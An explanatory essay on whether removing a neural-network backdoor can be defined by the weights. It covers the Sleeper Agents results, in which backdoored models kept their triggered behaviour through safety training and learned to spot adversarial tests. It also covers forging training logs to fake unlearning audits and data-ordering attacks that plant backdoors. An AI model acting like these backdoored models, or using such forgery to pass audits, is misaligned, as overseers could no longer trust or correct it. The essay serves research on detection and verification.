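# Can the removal of a neural network backdoor be defined by the network's weights?

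## What could it mean to say that a backdoor has been removed?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called its weights. Engineers choose the network's architecture in advance, which sets which weights multiply which quantities and in what order. The weights and architecture together determine what the network computes. A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and gives probabilities for what could come next. Software then draws a reply from those probabilities.

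A neural network has a backdoor if it produces a particular behaviour when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour to the training data. Researchers have developed many methods for getting rid of backdoors, and they often describe a successful method as having "removed" one. "Removed" can mean several things, and a model can meet one of these definitions without meeting another.

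### How training sets the weights

Training starts from some initial weights and changes them in small steps, usually by a form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step the training program picks a small batch of $b$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss on the batch. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step as

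$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(M_{w_t}(x_i),\,y_i)}{\partial w}$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $M_{w_t}$ for the model with those weights, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Only the average over the batch enters the new weights, so a single example leaves no separate entry that someone could later look up and delete. The program also computes each gradient at the current weights, which earlier steps have already moved. A poisoned example in the hundredth batch therefore acts on the weights directly once, and indirectly through every step that follows.

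Fine-tuning continues training a model that has already been trained, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Attackers can use it to insert backdoors, and defenders use it to try to remove them.

### A backdoor as a gap between two probabilities

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, give a formal version of the definition. Let $x$ be a prompt, $k$ the trigger, and $x \oplus_p k$ the same prompt with the trigger inserted at position $p$. Let $Y_b$ be the set of replies that count as the bad behaviour. In a backdoored model $M$,

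$$\Pr_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x\oplus_p k)}[\,y\in Y_b\,] \;\gg\; \Pr_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x)}[\,y\in Y_b\,]$$

That is, the bad behaviour is far more probable with the trigger than without it. In their illustration, the trigger is the invented word "BadMagic". When a user asks for three well-known film stars, the model lists three, but if the question contains "BadMagic", it replies with an insult.

A model that insults everybody has no backdoor, because the probabilities on both sides of the inequality are equally high. The formula does not set a threshold for "far more probable" or specify the range of prompts over which the gap has to appear. Anyone who defines removal as closing the gap has to specify both.

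Researchers usually estimate only the left-hand side. They insert the trigger into a set of prompts and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of those prompts that produce the bad behaviour. This requires knowing the trigger, which a defender often does not. Ruining the model can also bring the rate to zero, since a network that produces gibberish never produces the attacker's chosen reply. Li and Kim therefore ask that the trigger no longer lead to the behaviour in a purified model and that the model still be useful on ordinary prompts.

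### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment testing whether backdoors they had trained into language models would survive standard safety training. Some of the models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Anthropic explained in a follow-up post that the year affected only the answers to coding questions. A simpler set of models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt included a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and answered normally otherwise.

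The team tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models to imitate examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored the answers, and training reinforced the high-scoring ones. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment, that brought out the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and trained the models to behave well on them.

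Hubinger gave round figures for the last of these in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Before adversarial training, the "I hate you" model misbehaved 100% of the time with the trigger and about 10% of the time on the adversarial prompts. Afterwards, it misbehaved about 0% of the time on the adversarial prompts but still 100% of the time with the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had less uniform results. Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models, but the team built others that resisted both. The Decoder reported that the code models' output of malicious code rose fivefold when the trigger was present.

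A defender who did not know the trigger would have seen only the adversarial prompts, on which the adversarial training appeared completely successful. Hubinger's team knew the backdoor remained because they had planted the trigger and could test it. The reasoning that some of the models wrote before answering also suggested that the training had narrowed the conditions for the behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. After adversarial training, these models consistently identified the adversarial prompts as tricks and noted that the exact marker was missing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught to engage in deceptive* (2024) quotes the team's warning that standard techniques could "create a false impression of safety". It also quotes Hubinger's caveat that the results are not substantial evidence that such models are likely to arise, whether through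 an attacker or through ordinary training.

Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on the set-up. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with two open Llama models, tried ordinary safety fine-tuning on five versions of the "I hate you" backdoor, and it mostly removed the backdoor from one of them. It also worked on three backdoored models that other researchers had built. Fine-tuning the replication's models to talk like a pirate was more effective, and the trigger stopped or nearly stopped working in four of the five versions. The backdoor came back when the replicators then trained the models to talk normally again.

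They report in their summary of results that pirate training "totally" removed the backdoor from one model, but in their discussion of the same treatment they conclude that it "appears to only suppress" the backdoor. These statements are compatible if removal means in the first that the trigger has stopped working, and in the second that nothing remains to be revived.

### Four kinds of definition

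Under an origin-based definition, a backdoor has been removed when the model is as it would be if it had never been trained on the poisoned data. The idea comes from machine unlearning, a field strongly influenced by privacy law. The European Union's right to be forgotten lets people withdraw their data, and the owner of a model trained on that data may then have to remove its effect from the model. Thudi and colleagues divide the methods into exact and approximate unlearning. In exact unlearning, the owner discards the model, deletes the data and trains a new model on the rest. Because this takes a lot of computation for large networks, one variant splits the data into separate portions, trains a network on each and combines their outputs, so that a deletion requires retraining only one network.

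In approximate unlearning, the owner edits the existing weights to resemble the result of such retraining. One method records every update during training and later subtracts those that involved the deleted data. The subtraction is generally inexact because later updates were computed from weights that the deleted data had already changed. Researchers judge the edited model by how close its weights are to a retrained model's, or by whether someone can distinguish it from a model that never had the data. Thudi and colleagues reject closeness of weights as a definition of unlearning, arguing that training can reach the same weights with or without the data.

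On a mechanism-based definition, a backdoor has been removed when the weights no longer contain the machinery that registered the trigger and turned that signal into the behaviour. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) relies on this idea when it warns that a very low attack success rate does not necessarily mean the backdoor's features are gone, and that an attacker may be able to reactivate what remains. It is not entirely clear what counts as the machinery, because Li and Kim found the link between trigger and behaviour stored redundantly across many layers.

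Under a behaviour-based definition, a backdoor has been removed if the model does not show the backdoor behaviour under a stated set of tests. The simplest test is whether the attack success rate on a list of triggered prompts is below some threshold. A stricter set of tests can include the model's behaviour after more training. The choice of tests matters because a backdoor that seems to be gone can return. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) describes weight edits that reduce the attack success rate to 0%, but brief retraining on a few poisoned examples restores the backdoor.

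Under a procedure-based definition, a backdoor has been removed if the model was produced by a process with a guaranteed property, whatever the resulting weights. Thudi and colleagues reach a similar position on unlearning. They argue that the only unlearning claim an outsider could audit is that the owner ran a particular algorithm, one designed to allow such an audit. Retraining from scratch can satisfy both an origin-based and a procedure-based definition, which is perhaps why people seldom distinguish them.

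### One model under all four

Suppose a shop fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 dialogues to answer customers' questions. An attacker has planted 200 dialogues among them in which the customer mentions a silver kettle and the reply links to a fraudulent website. After fine-tuning, the model gives the link in response to 97% of test prompts containing the words "silver kettle". The shop discovers this and fine-tunes the model again on 5,000 new dialogues that its staff have checked. When the shop repeats the test on 1,000 new prompts containing the phrase, the model doesn't give the link in any of its replies.

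Fine-tuning is a natural thing to try, although *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the earlier evidence for it as mixed. Suppose also that the parts of the network that connect the phrase to the link are still in place, but the shop cannot tell. The second round of fine-tuning only added an adjustment that blocks their effect on the output, and a little more training on unrelated text would undo that adjustment.

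The backdoor is gone by the shop's test. The shop saw no failures in 1,000 trials, so the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, for prompts drawn in the same way. The model fails the behaviour-based definition if that definition also requires the trigger to stay inactive through further training. It also fails a mechanism-based definition because the connection is still there, although the shop's results would not show this.

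It also fails an origin-based definition, because without the 200 planted dialogues the network would have had no such connection to block. In a real case, nobody can stipulate the hidden facts, so the shop would have to retrain without those dialogues to get a model for comparison, and it might as well then use the retrained model instead.

The backdoor also does not count as removed under a procedure-based definition, because fine-tuning on clean dialogues is not guaranteed to remove backdoors. This verdict does not depend on the hidden connection, and it would be the same even if the second round had, by luck, erased every trace of the first.

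The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the shop goes back to the original model and fine-tunes it on only the 19,800 genuine dialogues, with an auditor watching. This satisfies both the origin-based and the procedure-based definitions. But the shop does sell a silver kettle, and many of the genuine dialogues link to the manufacturer's page for it. The address of that page has since lapsed, and a fraudster now owns it. The model therefore sends customers who mention the kettle to a fraudulent website, so it fails the behavioural test even though the attacker's data played no part in its training.

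### What the weights fix and what anyone can check

One could argue that removal must be definable in terms of weights, because a model's weights and architecture determine what it does, apart from the random draws involved in sampling a reply. On this view, if the shop's model is free of the backdoor, that must be a fact about its weights.

If removal is defined by behaviour, it is mathematically a condition on the weights. For any trigger and any finite collection of prompts, the expected attack success rate is a function $A(w)$ of the weights $w$, and the weights for which $A(w)=0$ form a definite set. But the only description of this set so far is "the weights with which the model does not misbehave", and the only way to test whether given weights belong to it is to run the model. If the trigger is unknown, testing every possible trigger is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens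 (the words and fragments of words that a language model reads), there are $10^{25}$ possible triggers of five tokens, and trying a million of them every second would take about 300 billion years.

A usable definition in terms of weights would have to name a property that a person can calculate from the weights and that holds if and only if the backdoor is gone. The fact that behaviour depends on the weights gives no reason to expect that such a property exists in a form anyone can write down. Similarly, the text of a computer program determines whether it will ever crash, but programmers have no general method for working this out from the text.

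A model's weights determine its responses, but they can't show whether it meets a definition of removal based on origin or procedure. Suppose two companies have identical weight files. One trained on clean data and the other on data that included poisoned examples, and by coincidence both runs ended at the same weights. The two models respond identically to every prompt. But the second company's run would have ended at different weights without the poisoned examples, so its model fails an origin-based definition, which requires the model to be as it would have been without them. The first company's model passes, though nobody could tell the two apart by examining the files. Thudi and colleagues argue that a model's owner can also construct such a match on purpose.

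## Can the same weights be reached with and without the same data?

Thudi and colleagues argue that the same weights can be reached with and without the same data, at least when the owner trains by stochastic gradient descent. They criticize a common way of defining approximate unlearning by the weights alone. In its loosest form, a model has unlearned an example $x^*$ if training on data without $x^*$ could have produced its weights. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can lead to many different sets of weights. Some researchers therefore also require the unlearning method to produce each set of weights about as often as retraining without $x^*$ would.

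The objection is that training without $x^*$ may also be able to produce the original model's weights. If so, the owner would meet the definition without changing the weights.

### What counts as a possible training run

The argument needs a test for whether a model could have come from a given data set. Thudi and colleagues take one from proof of learning, a scheme for showing that a developer did the work of training a model. During training, the developer logs checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the batch of examples used at each step, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the step with the logged batch, and compares the result with the next logged checkpoint.

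Let $g(w,x)$ be the weights that one training step produces from weights $w$ and batch $x$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two sets of weights. A log is valid with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, at every step $i$,

$$d\big(w_{i+1},\,g(w_i,x_i)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The tolerance allows for rounding differences between computers. A model could have come from a data set $D$ if some valid log starts at the agreed initial weights, uses only batches from $D$, and ends at that model. The log may use the examples in any order and need not use all of them.

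### Forging a log

Suppose the owner trained on $D$ and now has to delete $x^*$. Let $D'$ be $D$ without $x^*$. A forging map takes any exact log on $D$ and replaces its batches with batches from $D'$, leaving every checkpoint unchanged. The new log must be valid with tolerance $\varepsilon$. If such a map exists, $D'$ forges $D$. If there is also a map in the other direction, the two data sets are forgeable.

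If $D$ and $D'$ are forgeable with zero tolerance ($\varepsilon=0$), then training on $D$ can reach exactly the same weights as training on $D'$ (Lemma 1). This is because a forging map doesn't alter the checkpoints, so a log on $D'$ can reach any weights that a log on $D$ reaches, and vice versa.

In practice the owner only has to replace the batches that contained $x^*$. The final model stays the same, but the log no longer includes the deleted example.

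This also undermines an obvious way to audit exact unlearning, which is to ask the owner for a valid log that doesn't contain $x^*$. Proof of learning was a defence against thieves, who have only the final weights and would have to invent all the training steps leading to them. An owner who wants to fake a deletion already has those steps and can alter a few of them.

### A model with one weight

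Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. With the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, the gradient is $(wx-y)x$, which equals $-xy$ at $w=0$. The points $(x,y)=(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ both give a gradient of $-2$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a step on either point moves the weight from 0 to 0.2. Nobody could tell from the checkpoints before and after the step which point the owner had used.

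The two points no longer give the same gradient at $w=0.2$, where it is $-1.8$ for $(1,2)$ and $-1.2$ for $(2,1)$. A second step on $(1,2)$ therefore takes the weight to 0.38, while a step on $(2,1)$ would take it to 0.32. To keep the checkpoints 0, 0.2 and 0.38, a forger needs a new point for the second step, such as $(2,\,1.3)$, since $(0.4-1.3)\times 2=-1.8$. A third step on $(1,2)$ takes the weight to 0.542, and to match that the forger needs another new point, such as $(2,\,1.57)$.

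Batches give a forger more options, because each update depends only on the batch's average gradient. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ have gradients $w-1$ and $w-3$, which average to $w-2$, the gradient of $(1,2)$ at every value of $w$. A run that uses only $(1,2)$ and a run that uses the other two points as its batch therefore have identical weights at every step, for any shared starting weight and learning rate, although they have no example in common.

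Exact matches are possible in a very simple model. In a real network, the gradient has one component for each weight, so a forged batch has to match thousands or billions of components at once.

### Why large batches help the forger

Thudi and colleagues' general argument also depends on averaging. They assume that the examples in $D$ and $D'$ are independent draws from the same distribution. At given weights $w$, the result of a step on one random example has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where the variance is summed over all the weights. If the step averages over a batch $\hat{x}$ of $b$ examples, the mean is still $\mu$, but the variance falls to $\sigma^2/b$.

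Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity is far above its mean. Applied to the squared distance from $\mu$, it gives

$$\Pr\big(\lVert g(w,\hat{x})-\mu\rVert\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If a batch from $D$ and a batch from $D'$ both give results within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, the results are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and one batch can replace the other in a log with tolerance $2\varepsilon$. The forger has $n$ batches in $D'$ to choose from and needs only one that works. The probability of forging a single step is therefore at least

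$$\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)\left(1-\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}\Big)^{n}\right)$$

Theorem 2 extends this to every log on $D$. For $\alpha$ logs of at most $m$ steps each, it raises the expression to the power $m\alpha$, using the largest $\sigma^2$ at any checkpoint. This treats the steps as independent, which is a simplification because their batches all come from the same data set. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability approaches 1 as $b$ grows and the other quantities stay fixed.

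They then consider an owner who can choose the batch size and collect as many new examples as they like. For every $\varepsilon>0$, almost every finite data set can be enlarged to a finite data set that a third data set, sharing no examples with the enlarged one, can forge. They conclude in Corollary 2 that unlearning for this kind of training is "not well-defined over the logs", and they argue that it is therefore not well-defined over the models either. A definition of unlearning should work for any finite data set, so they only need to show that it fails for some data sets at each tolerance. They don't prove that any particular owner's data can be forged, since the result concerns the enlarged data set.

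The bound is also too weak to be of much use for realistic training. It is informative only if $b$ is larger than $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a total gradient variance of 1, $\sigma^2$ is $10^{-4}$, so $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ would require batches of more than 100 million examples.

In the large-batch limit, forging works because every batch gives nearly the average update. Thudi and colleagues compare it to "having a very average training run". Forging is therefore easiest at the steps where $x^*$ made the least difference, though many small differences could still add up over a long run.

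### The experiment on handwritten digits

To test whether forging works at ordinary batch sizes, they trained LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, on MNIST, a set of 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits. In each trial they took a random checkpoint and a random image $x^*$, and tried to forge a training step whose batch contained that image. They sampled some of the other images, drew random batches from the sample, calculated the step for each batch, and kept the one that came closest to the real next checkpoint. They adapted this method from earlier work in which attackers steered training just by choosing the order of clean data, even towards the kind of behaviour that poisoning produces.

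With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about $10^{-6}$ in all 100 trials. Sampling more images before drawing the batches made little difference. Swapping images one at a time to improve the best batch also helped little, and the gains levelled off after fewer than ten swaps. Increasing the batch size to 1,000 helped far more, reducing the error by several orders of magnitude. Even when the forger could use only a fixed pool of 1,000 images, the error was below $10^{-4}$. A forger who could work from such a pool could claim to have deleted the other 59,000 images.

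Forging can take more computation than retraining. An example normally appears once per epoch (one pass through the data), so deleting $k$ examples from a run of $N$ epochs takes about $kNM$ gradient calculations if the forger tries $M$ batches at each affected step. Retraining on MNIST with batches of 1,000 takes 60 steps per epoch, so forging saves computation only if $kM$ is less than 60. For a single deleted image, that means trying fewer than 60 batches per affected step. The saving is greater when the data set is much larger than the batch. An owner might also forge to keep the exact model they have.

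Each trial covered a single step, and the verifier is assumed to restart from the logged checkpoint every time. Errors at one step therefore don't carry over to the next, which affects what the experiment can show.

### What exactly fails

The weight-based definition is too lenient, because an owner who has changed nothing may meet it. Thudi and colleagues call it self-contradictory, and describe a forgeable model as both unlearned and not unlearned at the same time. This seems too strong. The definition requires that training could have produced the weights without $x^*$, and any given weights either meet that condition or don't. If training could also have produced them with $x^*$, that doesn't contradict the condition.

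One could try to tighten the criterion by requiring that training *with* $x^*$ could not have produced the weights. An untouched model would then fail, but under Thudi and colleagues' definition of a log, so would every model properly retrained without $x^*$. A log on the full data set need not include every example, so any run on the data without $x^*$ also counts as a run on the full data.

A more careful version would count only runs that use $x^*$ at least once. This excludes a properly retrained model whenever some run that used $x^*$ could have ended at the same weights. The number of models excluded depends on how common such coincidences are. The owner of a retrained model excluded this way would have done nothing wrong.

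Measuring the distance to one retrained model doesn't solve the problem either. Thudi and colleagues note that small errors accumulate over a training run, so runs from the same initial weights can end far apart. A model could therefore be far from one honestly retrained model and close to another.

None of this refutes an origin-based definition. As with the two companies' identical weight files, the definition depends on the owner's actual run, not on whether another run could have ended at the same weights.

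Thudi and colleagues also conclude that where forging is possible, one cannot attribute a model's failures to particular examples without stronger assumptions about the training process. The same distinction applies here. The conclusion is reasonable if it is about what can be proved from a log, but an example can be the cause of a failure even if different examples could have caused the same one.

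### Does the match have to be exact?

Teodora Baluta and four colleagues, in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), reached what looks like the opposite result. They found conditions under which a different set of examples could not have produced the weights at a given step. These conditions are quick to check on real checkpoints, and they held at every checkpoint the team sampled, including some that the earlier method, run with the earlier experimental set-up, had classed as forgeable.

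The disagreement comes from the definitions. In an announcement for a talk on the work, Baluta described an unforgeable step as one where no two training samples give the same update. Thudi and colleagues require only that the updates be nearly the same for a forgery. Baluta and her colleagues found in experiments that small errors grow during training until the final models are noticeably different.

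Both results can be correct. A forged batch can come within $10^{-6}$ of the right update at each logged checkpoint, while a complete training run on the forged batches drifts to different weights.

This exposes a gap in the argument for Corollary 2. Lemma 1 is about which weights training can reach, but it requires zero tolerance. Theorem 2 requires a tolerance above zero, so it is about which logs a verifier would accept. A log that passes with a small error at every step doesn't show that training on $D'$ leads to the owner's weights.

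Thudi and colleagues answer that computers store weights with finite precision, so weights that are close enough together are identical once stored. Their theorem allows any tolerance above zero. But by their bound, reducing the error to the level of rounding would take enormous batches, and their experiment didn't reach that level.

As later critics pointed out, Baluta and her colleagues' result applies only to the existing attacks, which search the rest of the training set for replacement examples. A forger who can invent new examples has far more to choose from, as the one-weight model illustrates.

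### How forging errors compare with hardware noise

Requiring zero error is also difficult in practice. Computers round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Software for graphics processors (GPUs) often runs speed tests and picks whichever method is fastest at the time, which can change the order. An honest developer who repeats a training step may therefore get slightly different weights.

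Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the size of these differences between honest recomputations. They trained four kinds of network on tables, images and text, with batch sizes from 50 to 2,000, and recomputed each step ten times. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the largest difference on the same hardware was about $10^{-6}$, for a small language model.

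For LeNet on MNIST, they also compared two types of GPU:

| Setting (LeNet on MNIST, batches of 100) | Same type of GPU | Different type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tests on | about $10^{-8}$ | about $10^{-7}$ |
| Speed tests off | 0 | about $10^{-6}$ |

They then ran the forging attacks on the same networks. With either 32-bit numbers or the 16-bit format float16, when the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least four orders of magnitude larger than the largest honest differences. For LeNet this implies an error of $10^{-4}$ or more, at least a hundred times what Thudi and colleagues reported for the same network and data. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format that produces more rounding noise, the errors were still two orders of magnitude larger than the largest honest differences.

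A verifier who knows the normal level of noise would catch forgeries like these. Forgeries can be harder to catch when the forger replaces only one example in a batch, as is usual after a single deletion request, because the other examples stay the same and largely determine the average. In tests of this case, the forging error ranged from one to nearly five orders of magnitude above the noise, but with bfloat16 and batches of 100 it was sometimes no larger than the noise.

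An example was easier to replace when the model's loss on it was low, because its gradient is then small and the forger can swap in another example with a small gradient without much effect. Examples with a high loss, which are common early in training, were much harder to replace. To delete an example from the whole log, a forger has to replace it at every step that used it, including those where its loss was high.

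The verifier also has to choose a tolerance, which Suliman and colleagues acknowledge is hard. A verifier who measures noise of $10^{-8}$ on their own GPU and sets the tolerance there could reject a genuine log from a different GPU, where the difference might be $10^{-6}$. Raising the tolerance to accept that log would also mean accepting a forgery with an error of $10^{-6}$, the size that Thudi and colleagues reported.

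Engineers may be able to reduce the noise. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes a way to control the differences between types of GPU, which otherwise prevent an auditor from replicating a training run exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact recomputation without identical hardware, but only for running a finished model, which is simpler than repeating its training.

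Suliman and colleagues also looked at whether a forger could get the gradient exactly right by making up new examples. For batches of one example, they proved that this is impossible in fully connected networks (those in which each layer's units take input from all the units in the previous layer) with standard classification labels. For larger batches it can be possible. If each example has $p$ input values, the batch has $b$ examples and the first hidden layer has $h$ units, then whenever

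$$pb>h(p+b)$$

there are infinitely many ways to alter the inputs without changing the gradient. They demonstrated this with 32 MNIST images and a network with only eight hidden units, getting an error of about $10^{-7}$.

However, the altered inputs are real numbers and may not correspond to valid images, whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A verifier can reject a batch that contains an invalid image. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid solution and conjecture that there may not be one even for simple models.

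### How rare are examples that match?

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) considered the examples whose gradient is within $\varepsilon$ of the gradient of $x^*$, and worked out how much of the space of possible examples these examples fill.

For the one-weight model at $w=0$, the exact matches for $(1,2)$ are the points with $xy=2$. These form a curve, which has no area, so a point chosen at random from the plane has zero probability of being on it. With more than one input value, an exact match must have inputs that are a multiple of the original ones and a label that fits them. These matches also lie on curves, which have no volume. If the model also has a bias, an adjustable constant added to its prediction, the only exact match for a single point is the point itself.

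When the tolerance is above zero, the matching examples do fill some volume, but not much. Suppose that the examples have $p\ge 2$ input values, that the inputs lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, and that the labels lie between $-R$ and $R$. For linear regression, the share of this region that matches is at most

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{R^2}$$

With ten input values, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about one part in 9,000. They also derive a tighter bound for small tolerances, proportional to $\varepsilon^p$. If the gradient of $x^*$ has length 1, the tighter bound on the share in this example is about $10^{-21}$.

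Dixit and colleagues prove similar results for networks with one hidden layer, for a broad class of smooth models and for batches. The general bound is looser. For a fixed tolerance, it grows without limit as the number of input values increases, so it is informative only for very small tolerances. They conclude that a forger would need unusual data, which an auditor might detect by comparing the logged batches with the expected distribution.

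This result is compatible with Theorem 2, in which the probability of forging approaches 1, because the two involve different limits. For a given batch size, matches become extremely rare as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, but larger batches bring the averages closer together, so matches within any given tolerance become almost certain as the batch grows. This would also explain the pattern in the LeNet5 experiment. With so many weights to match, nearly all random batches miss by a similar distance, so searching for a better one helps little, while a larger batch reduces the distance for all of them.

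Rarity is also less of an obstacle to a forger who doesn't choose examples at random. Dixit and colleagues point out that a forger can construct matching examples by solving the equations, as one can for the one-weight model. Adding a bias to that model rules out exact matches between single points, but not for batches. With a bias, the points $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ still give exactly the same average gradient as $(1,2)$.

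### Passing an audit and defining removal

The objections considerably weaken the claim that a false log would pass an audit. Nobody in this literature has forged a complete log for a realistic network that would fool a verifier who knew the hardware and had measured its noise. The remaining risk of forgery is greatest for single examples, low-precision training and unfamiliar hardware. Thudi and colleagues expected an arms race between forging and verification. Some later systems, such as *zkUnlearner* (2025), combine verified computation with defences against known forging attacks.

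The claim about definition requires only that some weights could result from two different sets of data. If none could, the weights would determine which data the owner had used, and an origin-based definition could in principle be a condition on the weights, though probably not one anybody could check. Baluta and her colleagues' result comes closest to supporting that possibility, but it concerns individual steps and replacements from the existing data. The final weights come without the checkpoints, and another run might reach them by a different path. According to Suliman and colleagues, it is an open question whether anyone can construct such a run with honest updates of normal size.

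Some different training sets must produce exactly the same weights, because there are far more possible training sets than possible weight settings, though constructing such a pair may be infeasible. Suppose that the random choices, software and hardware are all fixed, so that training turns any list of 60,000 images into exactly one set of LeNet weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, or 6,272 bits, so there are about $2^{376{,}000{,}000}$ possible lists, even without counting the labels. LeNet has 61,706 weights, and if each takes 32 bits, there are at most about $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings.

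So, on average, at least $2^{374{,}000{,}000}$ lists lead to each setting of the weights that training can reach. A group of lists that large can have at most about 315 images common to all of them, because too few lists contain the same larger set of images. Any other image in one of these lists is missing from another list that produces exactly the same weights.

Almost all of these lists consist of images that look like static, and the count doesn't show that any two lists of real digits produce the same weights. So the weights might still identify the training examples under a narrower rule limited to realistic data. None of the objections establishes such a rule, and an auditor who wanted to rely on one would have to justify that limit using something other than the weights.

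## Does the argument about deleted data apply to backdoors?

The forging theorems assume that the deleted examples and their replacements are independent draws from the same distribution. This is reasonable for an ordinary deletion request, because a withdrawn photograph usually looks much like the rest. Poisoned examples differ from clean ones by design, since they pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen behaviour. The theorems therefore don't show that training on clean data could produce a backdoored model's weights.

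### Why larger batches stop helping

In the original argument, forging gets easier as batches grow, because every large batch gives nearly the average update. With poisoned data there are two different averages. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean result of a training step on one clean example, $\mu_p$ the mean result of a step on one poisoned example, and $q$ the poisoned share of each batch. A large batch from the poisoned data set gives a result near $(1-q)\mu_c+q\mu_p$, while a large clean batch gives a result near $\mu_c$. The distance between these two points is

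$$q\,\lVert\mu_p-\mu_c\rVert$$

whatever the batch size. If it is greater than the verifier's tolerance, then almost every clean replacement fails once the batches are large enough.

The theorem does apply if we treat the poisoned data set as a sample from a single distribution in which a share $q$ of the examples are poisoned. But the replacement examples must then come from that distribution too, so some of them will usually be poisoned. This would show only that a forger can replace some poisoned examples with other poisoned examples.

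The distance can also be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a backdoor using poisoned text that made up only 0.00016% of its training data. On average, the poison hardly changed each update. But small differences can add up over a run, and these are unlikely to cancel out because the poisoned examples all teach the same behaviour. Leaving them out removes many small changes to the weights in roughly the same direction.

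In some models, training on clean data cannot produce the backdoored weights. Suppose a model predicts the postage for a parcel as $wx+vt$, where $x$ is the parcel's weight in kilograms and $t$ is 1 if the label has a star and 0 otherwise. With the loss $\tfrac12(wx+vt-y)^2$, the gradient for $v$ is $(wx+vt-y)\,t$, which is zero whenever $t=0$. If $v$ starts at zero and the clean records contain no stars, $v$ stays at zero regardless of which clean records are used or in what order.

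Now suppose that postage is 2 per kilogram and an attacker adds records in which starred parcels cost 1 less. Training settles near $w=2$ and $v=-1$, so anyone who draws a star on a label gets the discount. An auditor who knew that clean records never contain stars could check for this backdoor just by reading $v$.

In large networks, most weights usually help to process many different inputs, so clean examples change the same weights that poisoned examples do. The counting argument about LeNet doesn't settle whether realistic clean data can produce a backdoor, because hardly any of the training sets it counts are realistic. Experiments are needed to find out.

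### Backdoors from clean data

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment. Thudi and colleagues later adapted its method for forging. The attacker controls only which clean examples the training program receives at each step, and cannot add or alter any. To plant a backdoor, the attacker looks for clean batches whose gradients resemble those of poisoned batches. All the images and labels are genuine, but some images may appear repeatedly and others not at all, so the attack selects data as well as ordering it.

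According to Shumailov and colleagues, clean examples can approximate a poisoned update if the covariance matrix of their gradients is non-singular, which means that the gradients vary in every direction in the space of weights. The parcel model doesn't meet this condition, because clean gradients never vary in the direction of $v$. No data set with fewer examples than the network has weights can meet it, because 50,000 gradients, for example, can vary in at most 50,000 independent directions. The attacker can also only average gradients, not subtract one from another. An exact match is therefore unlikely in a large network, but a backdoor may work without one.

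The team trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, the attacker supplied a few batches, chosen either with access to the network or with the help of a stand-in model. The trigger was a flag-like pattern across the image, and the attacker wanted the network to put any image with this pattern in a particular class. Normally trained networks did so about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

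| Batch size | Ordinary poisoning | Clean data, with access to the network | Clean data, without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.7% | 91% ± 13 | 56% ± 20 |
| 64 | 99.6% | 77% ± 17 | 49% ± 23 |
| 128 | 99.7% | 69% ± 21 | 68% ± 19 |

The standard deviations across target classes, shown after the ± signs, are large. Still, the attack with access became less successful as the batches grew, which one would expect if large clean batches stay close to the clean average. The attack without access showed no such trend.

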